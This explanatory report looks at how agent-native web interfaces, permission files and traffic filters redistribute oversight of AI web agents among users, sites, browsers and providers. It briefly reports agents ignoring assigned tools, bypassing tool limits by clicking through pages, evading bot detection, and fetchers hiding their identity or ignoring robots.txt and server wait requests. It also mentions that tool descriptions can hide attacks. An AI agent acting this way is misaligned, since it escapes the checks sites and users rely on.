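# How a web redesigned for AI agents would change where oversight and control sit

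## How AI agents use websites now, and what would change

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites for a user. The user types a request, such as booking a flight or cancelling a subscription, and the agent opens pages, fills in forms and presses buttons until it finishes or gets stuck. OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta all offer one. Some agents run in a browser on the user's own computer. Others, called hosted agents, run on the servers of the agent provider (the company that runs or supplies the agent), so the provider decides which services they can reach.

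Nearly all the pages AI agents visit were designed for human readers. Sites, browser makers and AI companies are now adding interfaces for agents: tools that a page declares, signed identities, permission files, directories and payment protocols. Each also determines, often as a side effect, who can allow, watch or stop an agent's action, or change its terms.

### How an agent works a page made for people

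*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent as working in a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is some representation of the current page. It chooses an action based on the user's request, this observation, and its earlier observations and actions. It can do roughly what a person can: click an element, type text, go to an address or switch tabs. An automation program such as Playwright, which controls a browser through code, performs the action. The page changes, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats.

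Kulikowski and More's *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for site owners, lists what usually goes into oₜ. A screenshot lets a vision model find a search box by its position, or treat a big Delete button with more caution than a small Help link. The page code, which the browser holds as a tree of nested elements called the DOM, shows which Buy button belongs to which product. The accessibility tree, a condensed version of the DOM that browsers produce for screen readers and similar software, lists the roles, names and states of the things a visitor can operate.

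Each view has gaps. A screenshot misses whatever is inside a closed drop-down menu. The DOM includes the menu, but also a lot of clutter. Lù and colleagues put the largest DOM trees at over a million tokens (the chunks of text by which AI companies bill). At $2 per million tokens, a 20-step task on such a page would cost about $40. That is a worst case at 2025 prices, and many agents trim the tree first. The DOM can also be misleading. If a developer builds a button out of a generic container, the DOM does not mark it as a button. The screenshot does show a button, but not what pressing it will do. Kulikowski and More say modern agents therefore check one view against another.

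This procedure is clumsy, but it can work well. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site and ran seven agents on it for 1,000 trials each, split between booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. All seven completed all the tasks, typically within three minutes. The test site was presumably easier to use than a real shop with pop-ups and sign-in checks. Still, pages designed for people are no longer much of a barrier in themselves, so agents can use them when a site offers no official interface for agents, or offers one on bad terms.

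### APIs and agent-native interfaces

Programs have long been able to use APIs, interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another on terms the API's owner sets. The program sends a structured request and gets a structured answer, without looking at a page. Lù and colleagues point out that web APIs usually offer far fewer actions than the page does, often lack simple functions such as sorting a list of products, and may block a program that sends too many requests. Agents that use APIs therefore keep falling back on the page.

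An agent-native interface is a website interface designed for AI agents rather than people. Lù and colleagues proposed one in outline, the Agentic Web Interface, and browser makers are testing a narrower version, WebMCP, which lets a page declare tools to an agent. Galilee, Papper and Galloni illustrate the difference in *Building an open Agentic Internet* with the task of adding an item to a to-do list. On an ordinary page, an agent has to parse the code, guess which button means "Add", and click it, which can fail if the layout has changed since the agent last read the page. If the page declares a tool for the task, the agent can instead make a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with stated inputs.

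The gain in reliability seems real, but somebody has to choose which functions to list. Lù and colleagues suggest that a site might let agents do more than its API allows and less than a human visitor can. That would be a sensible safeguard against an agent that goes wrong, but it would also let a shop leave out the function for cancelling a subscription. An agent can still use the ordinary human page when there is no agent-native interface or the interface's terms are bad. This fallback browsing limits how much a site can restrict agents, as long as sites keep the human page open to them.

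### Four powers, and a test for concentration

In this report, "control" over an agent's action means the powers to permit it, see it, stop it and set the rules for it. Seeing means knowing what the agent is doing or has done. Stopping means halting an action under way and, where possible, undoing it. Setting the rules means deciding in advance, for many users at once, which actions exist and on what terms. "Oversight" means seeing and stopping.

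Calling a power "concentrated" requires a test. A good start is Mark Nottingham's definition in the RFC Editor's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, which describes centralization as one entity or a small group being able to exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from an internet function. This suggests two questions about any power, namely how many independent parties hold it and whether users and sites can bypass a holder they dislike. The definition doesn't cover whether the people affected can contest a decision.

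Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, show why that last question should be considered separately. They compared four older technologies that acted for users, which were ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. Spam filters made inboxes much better, but the organized capacity to challenge how filtering worked collapsed. With ad blockers, Google redesigned the interface that Chrome extensions use, so that a blocker must declare its filtering rules in advance and can declare only a limited number. Google did not ban any blocker, and it defended the change on grounds of security and performance. Firefox kept the older interface, so users can avoid the change by switching browsers. These cases show that a user can be better served and have less say at the same time, though four cases that the researchers selected themselves cannot establish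 a general rule.

A power is spread out when several independent parties hold it, others can bypass any one of those parties, and the people affected have somewhere to take their objections. A power can meet only some of these conditions.

### A $60 kettle on today's web

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a $60 kettle and lends it a browser already signed in to a shop. Giving an agent authority to act within stated limits is called delegation. The agent provider's rules apply from the start, so the agent may refuse the task or may have to ask before it pays. How far the provider must put the user first is less clear. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body that its members have not endorsed, holds that software acting for a person on the web owes that person protection, honesty and loyalty. But according to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), nothing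 currently requires the companies behind AI agents to disclose conflicts of interest. The agent could therefore list a kettle from one of the provider's partners first without the user knowing about the partnership.

The agent next looks for a shop, perhaps through a search engine, and sends a request to its site. The request often passes through a traffic intermediary, a company such as Cloudflare that filters requests before they reach a site. The intermediary can let the agent in, give it a puzzle to solve, or block it. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that a record 21.9% of agent traffic on the company's network was blocked in August 2026.

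But a filter has to recognize agents before it can block them for being agents. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested. Their own classifier, which also used typing, scrolling and mouse movement, caught all seven. Detection may therefore improve, although agents may in turn learn to type more like people.

After passing the filter, the agent reads the product page and puts the kettle in the basket. The shop can see which pages the agent opened, but not the user's instruction or the rival kettles the agent rejected. At checkout, the payment network (the card company and the banks behind it) sees the merchant and the amount, and can decline the charge.

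| Party | Permit | See | Stop | Set rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the task, budget and sign-in | The agent's account of its work, the receipt, sometimes the live screen | Halts the agent or cancels the order | For this purchase only |
| Agent provider | Decides which tasks and sites the agent will take on | With a hosted agent, nearly every step | Halts the agent or suspends the account | Usage policy, defaults, when to ask the user |
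| Browser | Gives the agent access to pages | The pages it loads | Disables an extension or blocks a site | What extensions and agents can do |
| Traffic intermediary | Lets requests through | Requests and signs of automation | Blocks or challenges | Default filters, which sites can change |
| Shop | Accepts the order | Page visits, account and order | Refuses the order or closes the account | Prices, terms of service, what the site offers |
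| Payment network | Approves the charge | Merchant, amount and card | Declines the charge | Fraud and dispute rules |

Any one of the parties in the table can stop the purchase. This helps when the agent is about to make a mistake, such as ordering sixty kettles, but it also lets a shop turn a user away simply because it prefers customers without agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing law and terms of service leave platforms and security companies almost unlimited discretion to block agents. One issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US lawsuit over a shopping agent, is whether an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's.

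Each party sees only part of the task. The shop sees what happens on its own pages, and the bank sees the amount paid. If the agent is hosted, its provider comes closest to seeing the whole task. The user, who pays the $60, may get little more than a summary.

An agent-native interface would change several of these cells. If the shop declared a "buy" tool, it would know that an agent was calling, and it could make the tool require the user's confirmation for large orders. If the tool required a signed identity, whoever vouched for the agent would become a seventh party with the power to refuse. If providers sent their agents first to shops with tools, a shop without them might lose sales without knowing it.

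### How much of the traffic is agents

The agent buying the kettle is a web agent, one of a small class of automated visitors that operate a site instead of only collecting its pages. Headlines about bots overtaking humans mostly concern other classes. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, copy pages to train models. Search fetchers gather pages so that an AI product can answer questions. Some build an index in advance, and others fetch a page when a user asks. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) points out that because the user receives an answer instead of the page, neither the user nor the publisher can see what changed between the page and the answer.

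*AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* reports that AI crawlers made 22.12% of requests from verified bots on Cloudflare's network that quarter, AI search fetchers made 7.03%, and assistants fetching pages when a user asks made 3.35%. Verified bots identify themselves, so these figures exclude agents that browse under an ordinary browser's name.

DataDome, a bot-detection company, tries to count those too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that DataDome counted nearly 25 billion AI requests in the same quarter, about half of them from two Meta crawlers. Agentic browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average of about 8.3 billion. In an earlier breakdown by HUMAN Security, which PPC Land reported, agents made up 1.7% of AI traffic in December 2025, while training crawlers made up 74% and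 real-time scrapers 24%.

The share is small but growing fast. DataDome's September figure was almost five times August's, and it tripled even without Muse, a Meta agent that became fully available on September 22. In HUMAN Security's August data, 80% of agent activity was on product and search pages and 2.1% was on checkout and payment pages. People seem to use agents to look at products far more often than to buy them.

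I would trust these numbers for their order of magnitude and direction, but not to the second digit. No company sees the whole web, and Fortune (2026) found that even the date when bots overtook humans is in dispute. Cloudflare puts it in June 2026, when bots made 57.5% of webpage requests, while the security company Thales puts it in 2023. The categories also change. Cloudflare's figure for training as a share of AI crawling was 79% in July 2025 and 52% in June 2026, but the two aren't directly comparable because the later count covers a broader set of crawlers, including ones that serve several purposes (*terms.txt*, 2026). Cloudflare, DataDome and HUMAN Security also sell tools for managing bots, so they may have a commercial interest in the figures they publish.

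### The gatekeepers already there

People already reach online services through intermediaries that can restrict access, so agent interfaces would not be the first to do so. *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) traces several earlier intermediaries: the domain name system, search engines, social media platforms, and "super apps" such as WeChat, where people pay, shop and use government services without leaving one company's app. App stores and browsers are also intermediaries.

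Some of these already do badly on the concentration test. According to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, Google supplies about 88% of referral traffic, the visits that sites receive through links elsewhere. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI products, so a site that wants to appear in its search results cannot easily refuse the AI use. Weiss and colleagues write for Cloudflare, which is also a gatekeeper, with more than 20% of the web behind its network.

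Rondina and colleagues say that AI agents differ in kind from earlier layers. They count a layer as structurally new if it brings an arrangement that no earlier layer had on at least one of six dimensions, and agents qualify on five. This criterion is easy to meet, since search engines, social media and super apps meet it too. Much of their evidence also concerns chatbots and answer engines, because agents that carry out tasks are still so recent. On the sixth dimension, governance (who defines and enforces the rules), they find only a change of degree, which may be the more telling result. The companies that write the rules may well be much the same as before, but an agent can choose a kettle and order it, whereas a search engine ranked the kettles and left the choice to the user. The useful comparison is therefore between each power that gatekeepers hold today and what it would become with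 agents.

### Where control might move

People who have thought about this give quite different answers, partly because they have different powers in mind.

Control could move to users. Pattison and colleagues want anyone entitled to use a service to generally be able to use it through an agent, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) asks whether account holders may choose how they exercise their own rights. Control could also return to sites. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) promises this through tools that let sites see who visits, decide who gets in and charge for access.

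Others expect control to gather in AI companies. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) warns that whoever ships the agent shapes its defaults and which services it can find. Control could instead gather in intermediaries. Galilee and colleagues, also writing for Cloudflare, describe a possible future in which a handful of companies own discovery, identity and payments. They hope open standards will prevent this, but they also place their employer "in the middle of all of this by design". Gamba and colleagues point to the standards bodies, noting that the board governing MCP (the Model Context Protocol, the common standard agents use to call outside tools and data sources) consists of platform providers and that user organizations have no formal standing.

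## Tools that websites declare for agents

A site can influence what agents do on it by declaring tools for them to call. There are two main ways to do this. With WebMCP, the tools run inside a web page and the agent calls them through the browser. With an MCP server, they run on the site's own servers, and the agent can call them with no page open. Both can offer the same functions, but only WebMCP puts a browser between the agent and the site.

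### How WebMCP works

Take the shop selling the $60 kettle. To let agents place orders, its developer adds a declaration to the product page. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document the format that Chrome accepts, and a declaration for the shop might look like this:

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "buy_kettle",
  description: "Order one kettle and charge the saved card.",
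  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      model: { type: "string" },
      max_price: { type: "number" }
    },
    required: ["model", "max_price"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async ({ model, max_price }) => placeOrder(model, max_price)
});
```

The name identifies the tool. The description is in ordinary English because the agent's language model uses it to determine whether the tool suits the task. The input schema lists the values the agent must supply, here a model number and a price limit. The last part, `execute`, runs the shop's own function for placing an order.

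When the page loads, it registers the tool with the browser. An agent working in that browser requests the list of available tools and calls `buy_kettle` with inputs such as model K200 and a limit of 60. The browser passes the inputs to the shop's function, which runs inside the page in the user's signed-in session. The function places the order and returns a result to the agent, such as "Ordered K200 for $60". For simple cases, the developer can instead annotate an existing HTML form, and the browser treats the form as a tool (Google Chrome, 2026).

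The `consequentialHint` line marks the purchase as a significant or irreversible action, so that a browser or agent can require the user's confirmation first. The shop supplies this line, and it is only a hint. The default is false, so the purchase looks harmless if the shop forgets the line or leaves it out to avoid interruptions. The maker of the browser or agent therefore decides when to ask. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a policy under which ChatGPT asks the user before any purchase, deletion or message, and no instruction from a website or its tools can waive this. ChatGPT also reviews each tool call before making it, partly because a tool's description can hide an attack.

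The user or the agent can cancel a call in progress. The browser then signals the shop's function to stop, but the function stops only if it is written to respond to the signal. Cancelling does not reverse an order that has already gone through.

The shop learns more from tool calls than it would from clicks, since each call arrives with a function name and clean inputs. But in Klepper and Beaufort's documentation, the call carries only those inputs and the cancellation signal, not the agent's identity or the user's original request. The user can watch the page change, and in ChatGPT can also open a list of the tools the page offers and the ones the agent recently used.

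### The open tab, and the state of the trial

According to OpenAI, a WebMCP tool does not carry over from one page to another, and closing the page removes it. An agent also has to visit a site to find out whether it has any tools, so WebMCP does not help a small kettle shop get noticed.

Google Chrome (2026) originally ruled out calling tools "headless", meaning in a browser that runs without a visible window. By October, Chrome had revised its documentation to state that headless use may be possible, but that the feature is still primarily for a local browser with a person in the loop. Headless use matters for oversight because a provider could run thousands of invisible browsers on its own servers and use the same tools with nobody watching the page.

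A second limit applies to the frames that many sites use to embed content from other companies, such as adverts or payment forms. A browser setting called a permissions policy stops these frames from registering tools unless the surrounding page explicitly allows it. An advert on the kettle shop's page therefore cannot offer the agent its own "buy" tool unless the shop permits it.

WebMCP is still an experiment. Chrome is running it as an origin trial, in which sites sign up to use an unfinished feature for a limited period. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) scheduled the trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimated that the feature would ship in version 157. Chromium recorded no support or opposition from the teams behind the Firefox and Safari engines. Microsoft's *WebMCP* trial for its Edge browser listed an expiry date of November 17, 2026. OpenAI supports the feature in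 the browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app, but not when ChatGPT works in Chrome.

The specification has kept changing during the trial. In *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, Nabors (2026) lists several functions that the specification's editors removed or replaced within months. Nabors also notes that the specification named a function for pausing a tool to ask the user a question but didn't define the steps it should follow. The specification is a draft from a W3C community group and is not on the W3C's standards track. Developers who adopt it now will probably have to rewrite some code.

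### What an MCP server changes

If the kettle shop ran an MCP server instead, it would offer the same `buy_kettle` function from its own computers. The user could ask the agent to buy the kettle once its price fell below $50, and the agent could do so at three in the morning with no page open.

Brosset (2026), who works on Microsoft's Edge browser, explains how WebMCP relates to MCP by splitting MCP into three layers: the tools themselves, the rules for how the two sides communicate, and the means of carrying their messages. WebMCP adopts only the first layer, so its tools look almost exactly like MCP tools, and the browser handles the rest. Brosset sees this as an advantage because the browser can enforce security policies and the site's developer doesn't have to implement a protocol. It also means that the two sides can't use WebMCP without going through the browser.

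| Party | With a WebMCP tool | With an MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Chooses the tools and runs them in the user's open page | Chooses the tools, runs them on its own server, and can decide which agents may connect |
| Browser | Lists the tools and carries each call, so it can block or log one | Has no part in the call |
| Agent provider | Decides whether its agent uses the tools | Also decides which servers its agent can reach |
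| User | Can watch the page and close the tab | Sees what the agent's app displays, and can disconnect the account |

When a site moves its tools from WebMCP to an MCP server, the browser loses its power to see and stop calls, and that power passes to the site and the agent provider. The site gains stronger control over access, because it can accept one provider and refuse another. With a hosted agent, the provider also gains control, because a user cannot simply open a server that the provider has not made available. The user probably loses the most, because there is no page to watch and the record of what happened is held by two companies.

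The browser is an independent check only if its maker is not also the agent's maker, though. OpenAI makes ChatGPT's built-in browser, and Google Chrome's *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) announced that Gemini in Chrome would soon support WebMCP. In each case, the same company would supply the agent and the browser that is supposed to mediate its calls. Running one company's agent as an extension in another company's browser avoids this.

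### The Agentic Web Interface proposal

Lù and colleagues propose an Agentic Web Interface, which is more ambitious than either mechanism but much less finished. They want an interface that is standardized across sites, safe, cheap to host, and easy for developers to maintain. It should give agents efficient representations that contain only the information a task requires. It should also be "human-centric", by which they mean that it preserves people's agency, safety and privacy. Users should be able to pause an agent partway through a task on any site and redirect it.

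Several of their suggestions bear directly on control. Access control lists would specify what an agent may access, separately from what its user may access. The agent could use a password manager to fill in a card number without reading it, and would need the user's explicit confirmation before deleting an account. To tell the user from the agent, the site could ask for a passkey or a fingerprint instead of a visual puzzle. An agentic task queue would let a site limit how many agents use it at once and make the rest wait, so that surges in agent traffic don't degrade the site for human visitors.

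Lù and colleagues distinguish their proposal from MCP in two ways. First, they say an MCP server does not track the state of the agent's visit, so an agent that has fetched a list of white shoes must request the whole list again to sort it by price. WebMCP largely avoids this problem because its tools run in a live page that already has a state. Second, MCP standardizes the messages but lets each site define its own functions. GitHub's server requires the owner and repository to fetch a file, while GitLab's requires a project number. WebMCP has the same gap, so two shops might offer the same action under different names, such as `buy_kettle` and `checkout`. Web Verbs, a later proposal, is meant to fill this gap with shared, typed functions.

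The proposal doesn't settle who would govern all this, and Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no blueprint. They say that site developers and users should be involved, but they assign the writing of the standard to a working group of experts from across machine learning. They don't say who would choose the experts or hear an appeal against them.

Access lists would let users set permission levels for agents and let sites limit which actions agents can execute. The proposal also has no rule for whose choice prevails if a user authorizes an agent to cancel a subscription but the site leaves cancellation off its list of permitted actions. A site could use the task queue to protect its servers, but it could also cap the queue at one agent to obstruct customers and justify the cap as traffic management. Most of the proposed safeguards would work equally well for a site that wanted to obstruct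 its customers.

### How much better tools are than clicking

The strongest argument for declared tools is that they make agents faster and more reliable. The evidence is fairly good on speed and cost but more mixed on reliability, where results depend heavily on which tools a site offers.

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compares four agents on 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a console or completing a checkout, in four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers. One agent browsed the ordinary pages, and another called each shop's MCP server. A third used NLWeb, an interface that adds a standard plain-language search function to MCP. The fourth searched an index of pages that a crawler had already collected. The study ran every task with four models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4).

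Averaged over the models, the browsing agent took 291 seconds and cost $0.52 per task, while the MCP agent took 62 seconds and cost $0.27. The MCP agent also had a higher F1 score, 0.75 compared with 0.67. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when an agent misses right offers or includes wrong ones. The gap was wider on carts and checkouts, where the MCP agent scored 0.92 and the browsing agent 0.77. The browsing agent did slightly better on vague requests, such as finding a keyboard suited to working away from a desk, scoring 0.63 to the MCP agent's 0.59.

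Some of that gain probably comes from better search rather than from tools as such. The MCP servers used a search engine that matches products by meaning, while the browsing agent had to use each shop's free-text search box and worked without screenshots. The agent with the crawled index got the best overall score, 0.77, without visiting the shops to search. When agents search this way, whether they find a shop's products depends less on the shop's own tools than on whoever runs the index.

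*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) found nearly the opposite on reliability. It used 729 tasks on three business platforms to compare an agent with ready-made MCP tools, one with a browser, and one that wrote its own commands to the platform's API. The figures below are the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Own API commands |
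|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The MCP agent was cheaper than the browser agent with every model, but it completed about half as many tasks. When asked to order an iPad, it found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket. Having more tools did not help. On ServiceNow, with 83 narrow tools, the MCP agents completed between 11.5% and 18.5% of tasks. They came closest to the other agents on ERPNext, where they had only seven general tools. Bechard and colleagues closed nearly the whole gap by replacing the narrow tools with one generic tool that could send any API request.

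The team chose these off-the-shelf MCP servers partly for their popularity and did not improve them, so a platform that built its own tools carefully could do better. *GUI vs. CLI* suggests, in a different setting, that what an agent can do with tools depends mainly on whether it has been given the right ones. The best agent working from the screen passed 59.1% of tasks, while the best one using prepared command-line skills passed 48.2%, which rose to 69.3% after the researchers added missing skills.

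Tools don't always save money either. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents, *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that adding tools to three existing agent systems generally increased the number of tokens they used. Only one of the three needed fewer steps, and it had only a few tools per site. When the library of functions is huge, the agent also has to search it for the right one.

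Meanwhile, agents have become much better at using screens. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same models the same operations either as on-screen controls or as an API, across four kinds of task. The two versions scored within four points of each other, and the screen version scored higher on two of the four. The tasks involved moving through 3D scenes and picking out objects in video, which is quite different from online shopping, but the design isolates the effect of the interface better than the shop experiment does. In ordinary desktop software, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completing 86.0% of tasks in August 2026 from the screen alone.

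### One format instead of 200,000 connections

A common format could also make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Suppose there are 20 agent providers and 10,000 sites. If each provider needs a custom connection to each site, that requires 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 connections. With one standard, each provider and each site implements it once, for a total of 20 + 10,000 = 10,020 implementations.

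A standard matters most for newcomers. Without one, a 21st provider would need 10,000 new connections to match its rivals, and most sites would have little reason to help a company with no users. A standard reduces that to one implementation. A new shop likewise needs one implementation instead of 20. Without a standard, the shop would probably connect only to the two or three largest providers, which would entrench them.

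The arithmetic is somewhat too optimistic, partly because a common format for declaring functions doesn't make the functions themselves the same. An agent still has to interpret each shop's version, which language models can mostly do, but it uses more tokens. In the shop experiment by Steiner and colleagues, shops using MCP each chose their own result format, while shops using NLWeb had to follow a shared vocabulary. The agents scored almost the same, but the MCP agent used about 140,000 tokens per task and the NLWeb agent about 71,000.

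Ordinary web pages are already a common format. An agent that can click needs no custom connections, so the 200,000 figure applies to a market in which agents depend on private APIs. A standard also makes connecting easier without giving anyone permission to connect. A site can run an MCP server and still accept only three agents.

### Whether sites get control back

WebMCP gives a site some power to set rules. The site writes the functions and their descriptions, decides which inputs they take, and can withdraw a tool at any time. The kettle shop might offer `buy_kettle` and `track_order` but no function for applying a discount code or cancelling an order. But OpenAI warns that tools may also expose functions that the visible page doesn't have.

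But an agent can still take an action that the shop hasn't listed as a tool. If no tool fits, OpenAI says ChatGPT may still be able to help through its regular browsing. The agent can open the shop's order history and press Cancel, as a person would. Leaving out the tool only makes cancellation slower and more expensive. Going by the averages from Steiner and colleagues, it would add nearly four minutes and 25 cents per task. That is too little to deter a user who wants $60 back, and both figures should fall as agents get better at using screens.

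Agents may also ignore a tool that does exist. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) gave agents a software task that they could do through either MCP tools or typed commands. Agents kept to the assigned MCP tools in only six of 21 runs. Prompting did not fix this, but removing access to typed commands did. Coding agents are especially used to typed commands, so web agents may stray less. Still, a site that wants agents to stay within its tools has an incentive to close the human page to them.

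The site therefore faces a trade-off in choosing its tools. Narrow tools give it the most control over what agents do, but the results from Bechard and colleagues suggest that agents will often fail with them and go back to the page, where the site has less control. Broad tools keep agents from going back to the page because they let agents do nearly everything. Bechard and colleagues recommend that platforms let agents do anything through the API that a user can do through the interface. That is good advice for a platform that wants automation to work, but a platform that follows it gives up most of its power to choose what agents can do.

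When agents can fall back on browsing a site, they can bypass a tool's useful limits as well as its obstructive ones. If a shop's `buy_kettle` tool refuses orders above ten kettles but the checkout page accepts them, an agent that has misread "6" as "60" can still order 60 by clicking through the page. To prevent this, the shop has to enforce the limit on its server, rather than only in the tool, so that it applies to tool calls, agents' clicks and human customers.

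## Permission files, and whether agents obey them

To enforce a limit on its server, a shop has to write and maintain code. Publishing the limit and relying on visiting programs to respect it takes much less work. Websites have done this since 1994 with robots.txt, a plain text file listing the parts of the site that crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) should leave alone.

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt after crawlers had overwhelmed his own site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). On June 30, 1994, most people then writing crawlers agreed on a version over a mailing list. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes it as "not enforced by anybody". A few days after the agreement, Koster wrote in *ANNOUNCE* (1994) that most working crawlers either used the file already or had promised to support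 it soon.

The convention stayed informal for decades, and developers interpreted it in slightly different ways. After a push from Google, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardized it in 2022 as RFC 9309.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The kettle shop's file might contain two groups of rules:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Allow: /checkout/delivery-costs
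```

A crawler that follows the convention downloads this file before it requests any pages. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022) sets out the next steps. The crawler looks for a group of rules with its own name. GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, has a group here that bars it from the whole site. A crawler without its own group follows the one marked with an asterisk. When two rules match the same address, the longer one applies, so these other crawlers may read the page on delivery costs but not the rest of the checkout. If the shop has no such file, crawlers may go anywhere. If the shop's server fails when they request the file, they must treat the whole site as off limits.

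The standard defines these rules precisely, but a crawler can ignore them. Koster writes that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and warns that listing a private path in the file makes that path public. A site that wants to keep visitors out needs a password or some other barrier.

### Why crawlers complied for so long

The big search engines obeyed anyway. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, attribute this partly to how little work it took. A site owner only had to upload a text file, and developers had to write the code for reading it just once. They also argue that a voluntary signal works when both sides already want roughly the same thing, as search engines and sites did. Nielsen (2024), in *The text file that runs the internet*, quotes The Verge's description of the exchange, in which sites let search engines copy their pages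 and the search engines sent them visitors in return.

The search engines also decided which rules their crawlers would recognize, and any other rule a site wrote had no effect. In 2006, publishers' associations proposed the Automated Content Access Protocol, a more detailed format for stating permissions. Search engines outside the project did not adopt it, and it failed.

AI companies send far fewer visitors back to the sites they crawl. Citing Cloudflare's data, the company TinyFish reports that Google's crawler reads about five pages for each visitor Google sends to a site, while Anthropic's ClaudeBot read 20,583 pages per visitor in early 2026. The comparison is a bit unfair, because ClaudeBot collects training data and was never meant to send visitors. But a site that gets no visitors in return has more reason to refuse a crawler, and a crawler that obeys the refusal loses the data.

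### What the compliance studies found

AI companies' demand for training data soon changed what sites wrote in their permission files. Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited the sites behind widely used training datasets and found that hardly any restricted AI crawlers in April 2023. By April 2024, according to the summary of the audit in *terms.txt*, restrictions covered more than 5% of the text in the datasets and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

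Sites that want publicity behave differently. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues read the permission files of 569 startup websites on October 7, 2026. Of these, 467 did not mention any AI crawler. Eighteen blocked at least one training crawler, and only three blocked a crawler for AI search. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and they caution that the results do not apply to publishers.

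Sites that do want to refuse AI crawlers have to keep track of their names. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) lists 63 of them. A new crawler is permitted until the site owner learns of it and adds its name, unless the site refuses every crawler it hasn't explicitly allowed, which risks shutting out search engines too.

Unlike these counts, a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) measured obedience, by serving controlled robots.txt files from the researchers' own servers. It tracked 3.9 million requests over 40 days, according to TinyFish. Compliance varied with the type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The study may overstate compliance, because it covered bots that declare who they are and would miss a crawler that poses as an ordinary browser.

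### Fetches that a user asked for

The newest measurements cover fetchers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, that request a page when a user asks a question. These fetchers may not count as crawlers, because they do not work their way through a site.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen and colleagues tested such fetchers between September 15 and November 10, 2026. They ran two websites, asked AI services questions about the pages, and logged every request. Each address carried a unique tag, so they could tell which service had sent a request even if the fetcher hid its name.

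| Company | Name the fetcher gives | Median requests per question | Requests robots.txt | Company's stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | No | Rules may not apply to user requests |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | Its bots respect robots.txt |
| xAI | An ordinary browser's | 6 | No | None in its documentation |

The robots.txt files on the test sites allowed everything, so the experiment shows which fetchers read the file, but not whether any of them, including Claude-User, would obey a ban. Still, a fetcher that never requests the file presumably has no record of which parts of the site are off limits. Chen and colleagues also tested ten consumer apps, and only one clearly requested the file before the page.

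OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" because a human starts the request and the fetcher does not crawl automatically. The wording of the standard gives this some support. Koster defines crawlers as automated clients, gives the example of search engines that follow successive links, and does not mention fetches that a user triggers. Nobody expects a browser such as Firefox to check robots.txt before it opens a page, either. Pattison and colleagues argue more broadly that an agent with a user's authority exercises the user's entitlement to read a page and does not need a new one.

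The comparison with a browser works best when each fetch serves one person, but Chen and colleagues found that one fetch often serves more than one. They had one account ask about a code on a page, then had a second account ask about a different code on the same page. With OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the second account could get the right answer without a new request to the site, because the services had kept a copy of the page. After the researchers changed a page, answers could reflect the old version for between about 30 minutes and a day or more. If the kettle shop raised its price to $70, customers might still be told $60, and the shop's log would not show how many of them had asked.

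Fetchers also put load on servers, and a human request does not reduce that load. Limiting server load was the original purpose of robots.txt. When the test server was overloaded and sent a standard message asking clients to wait, none of the three services waited as instructed.

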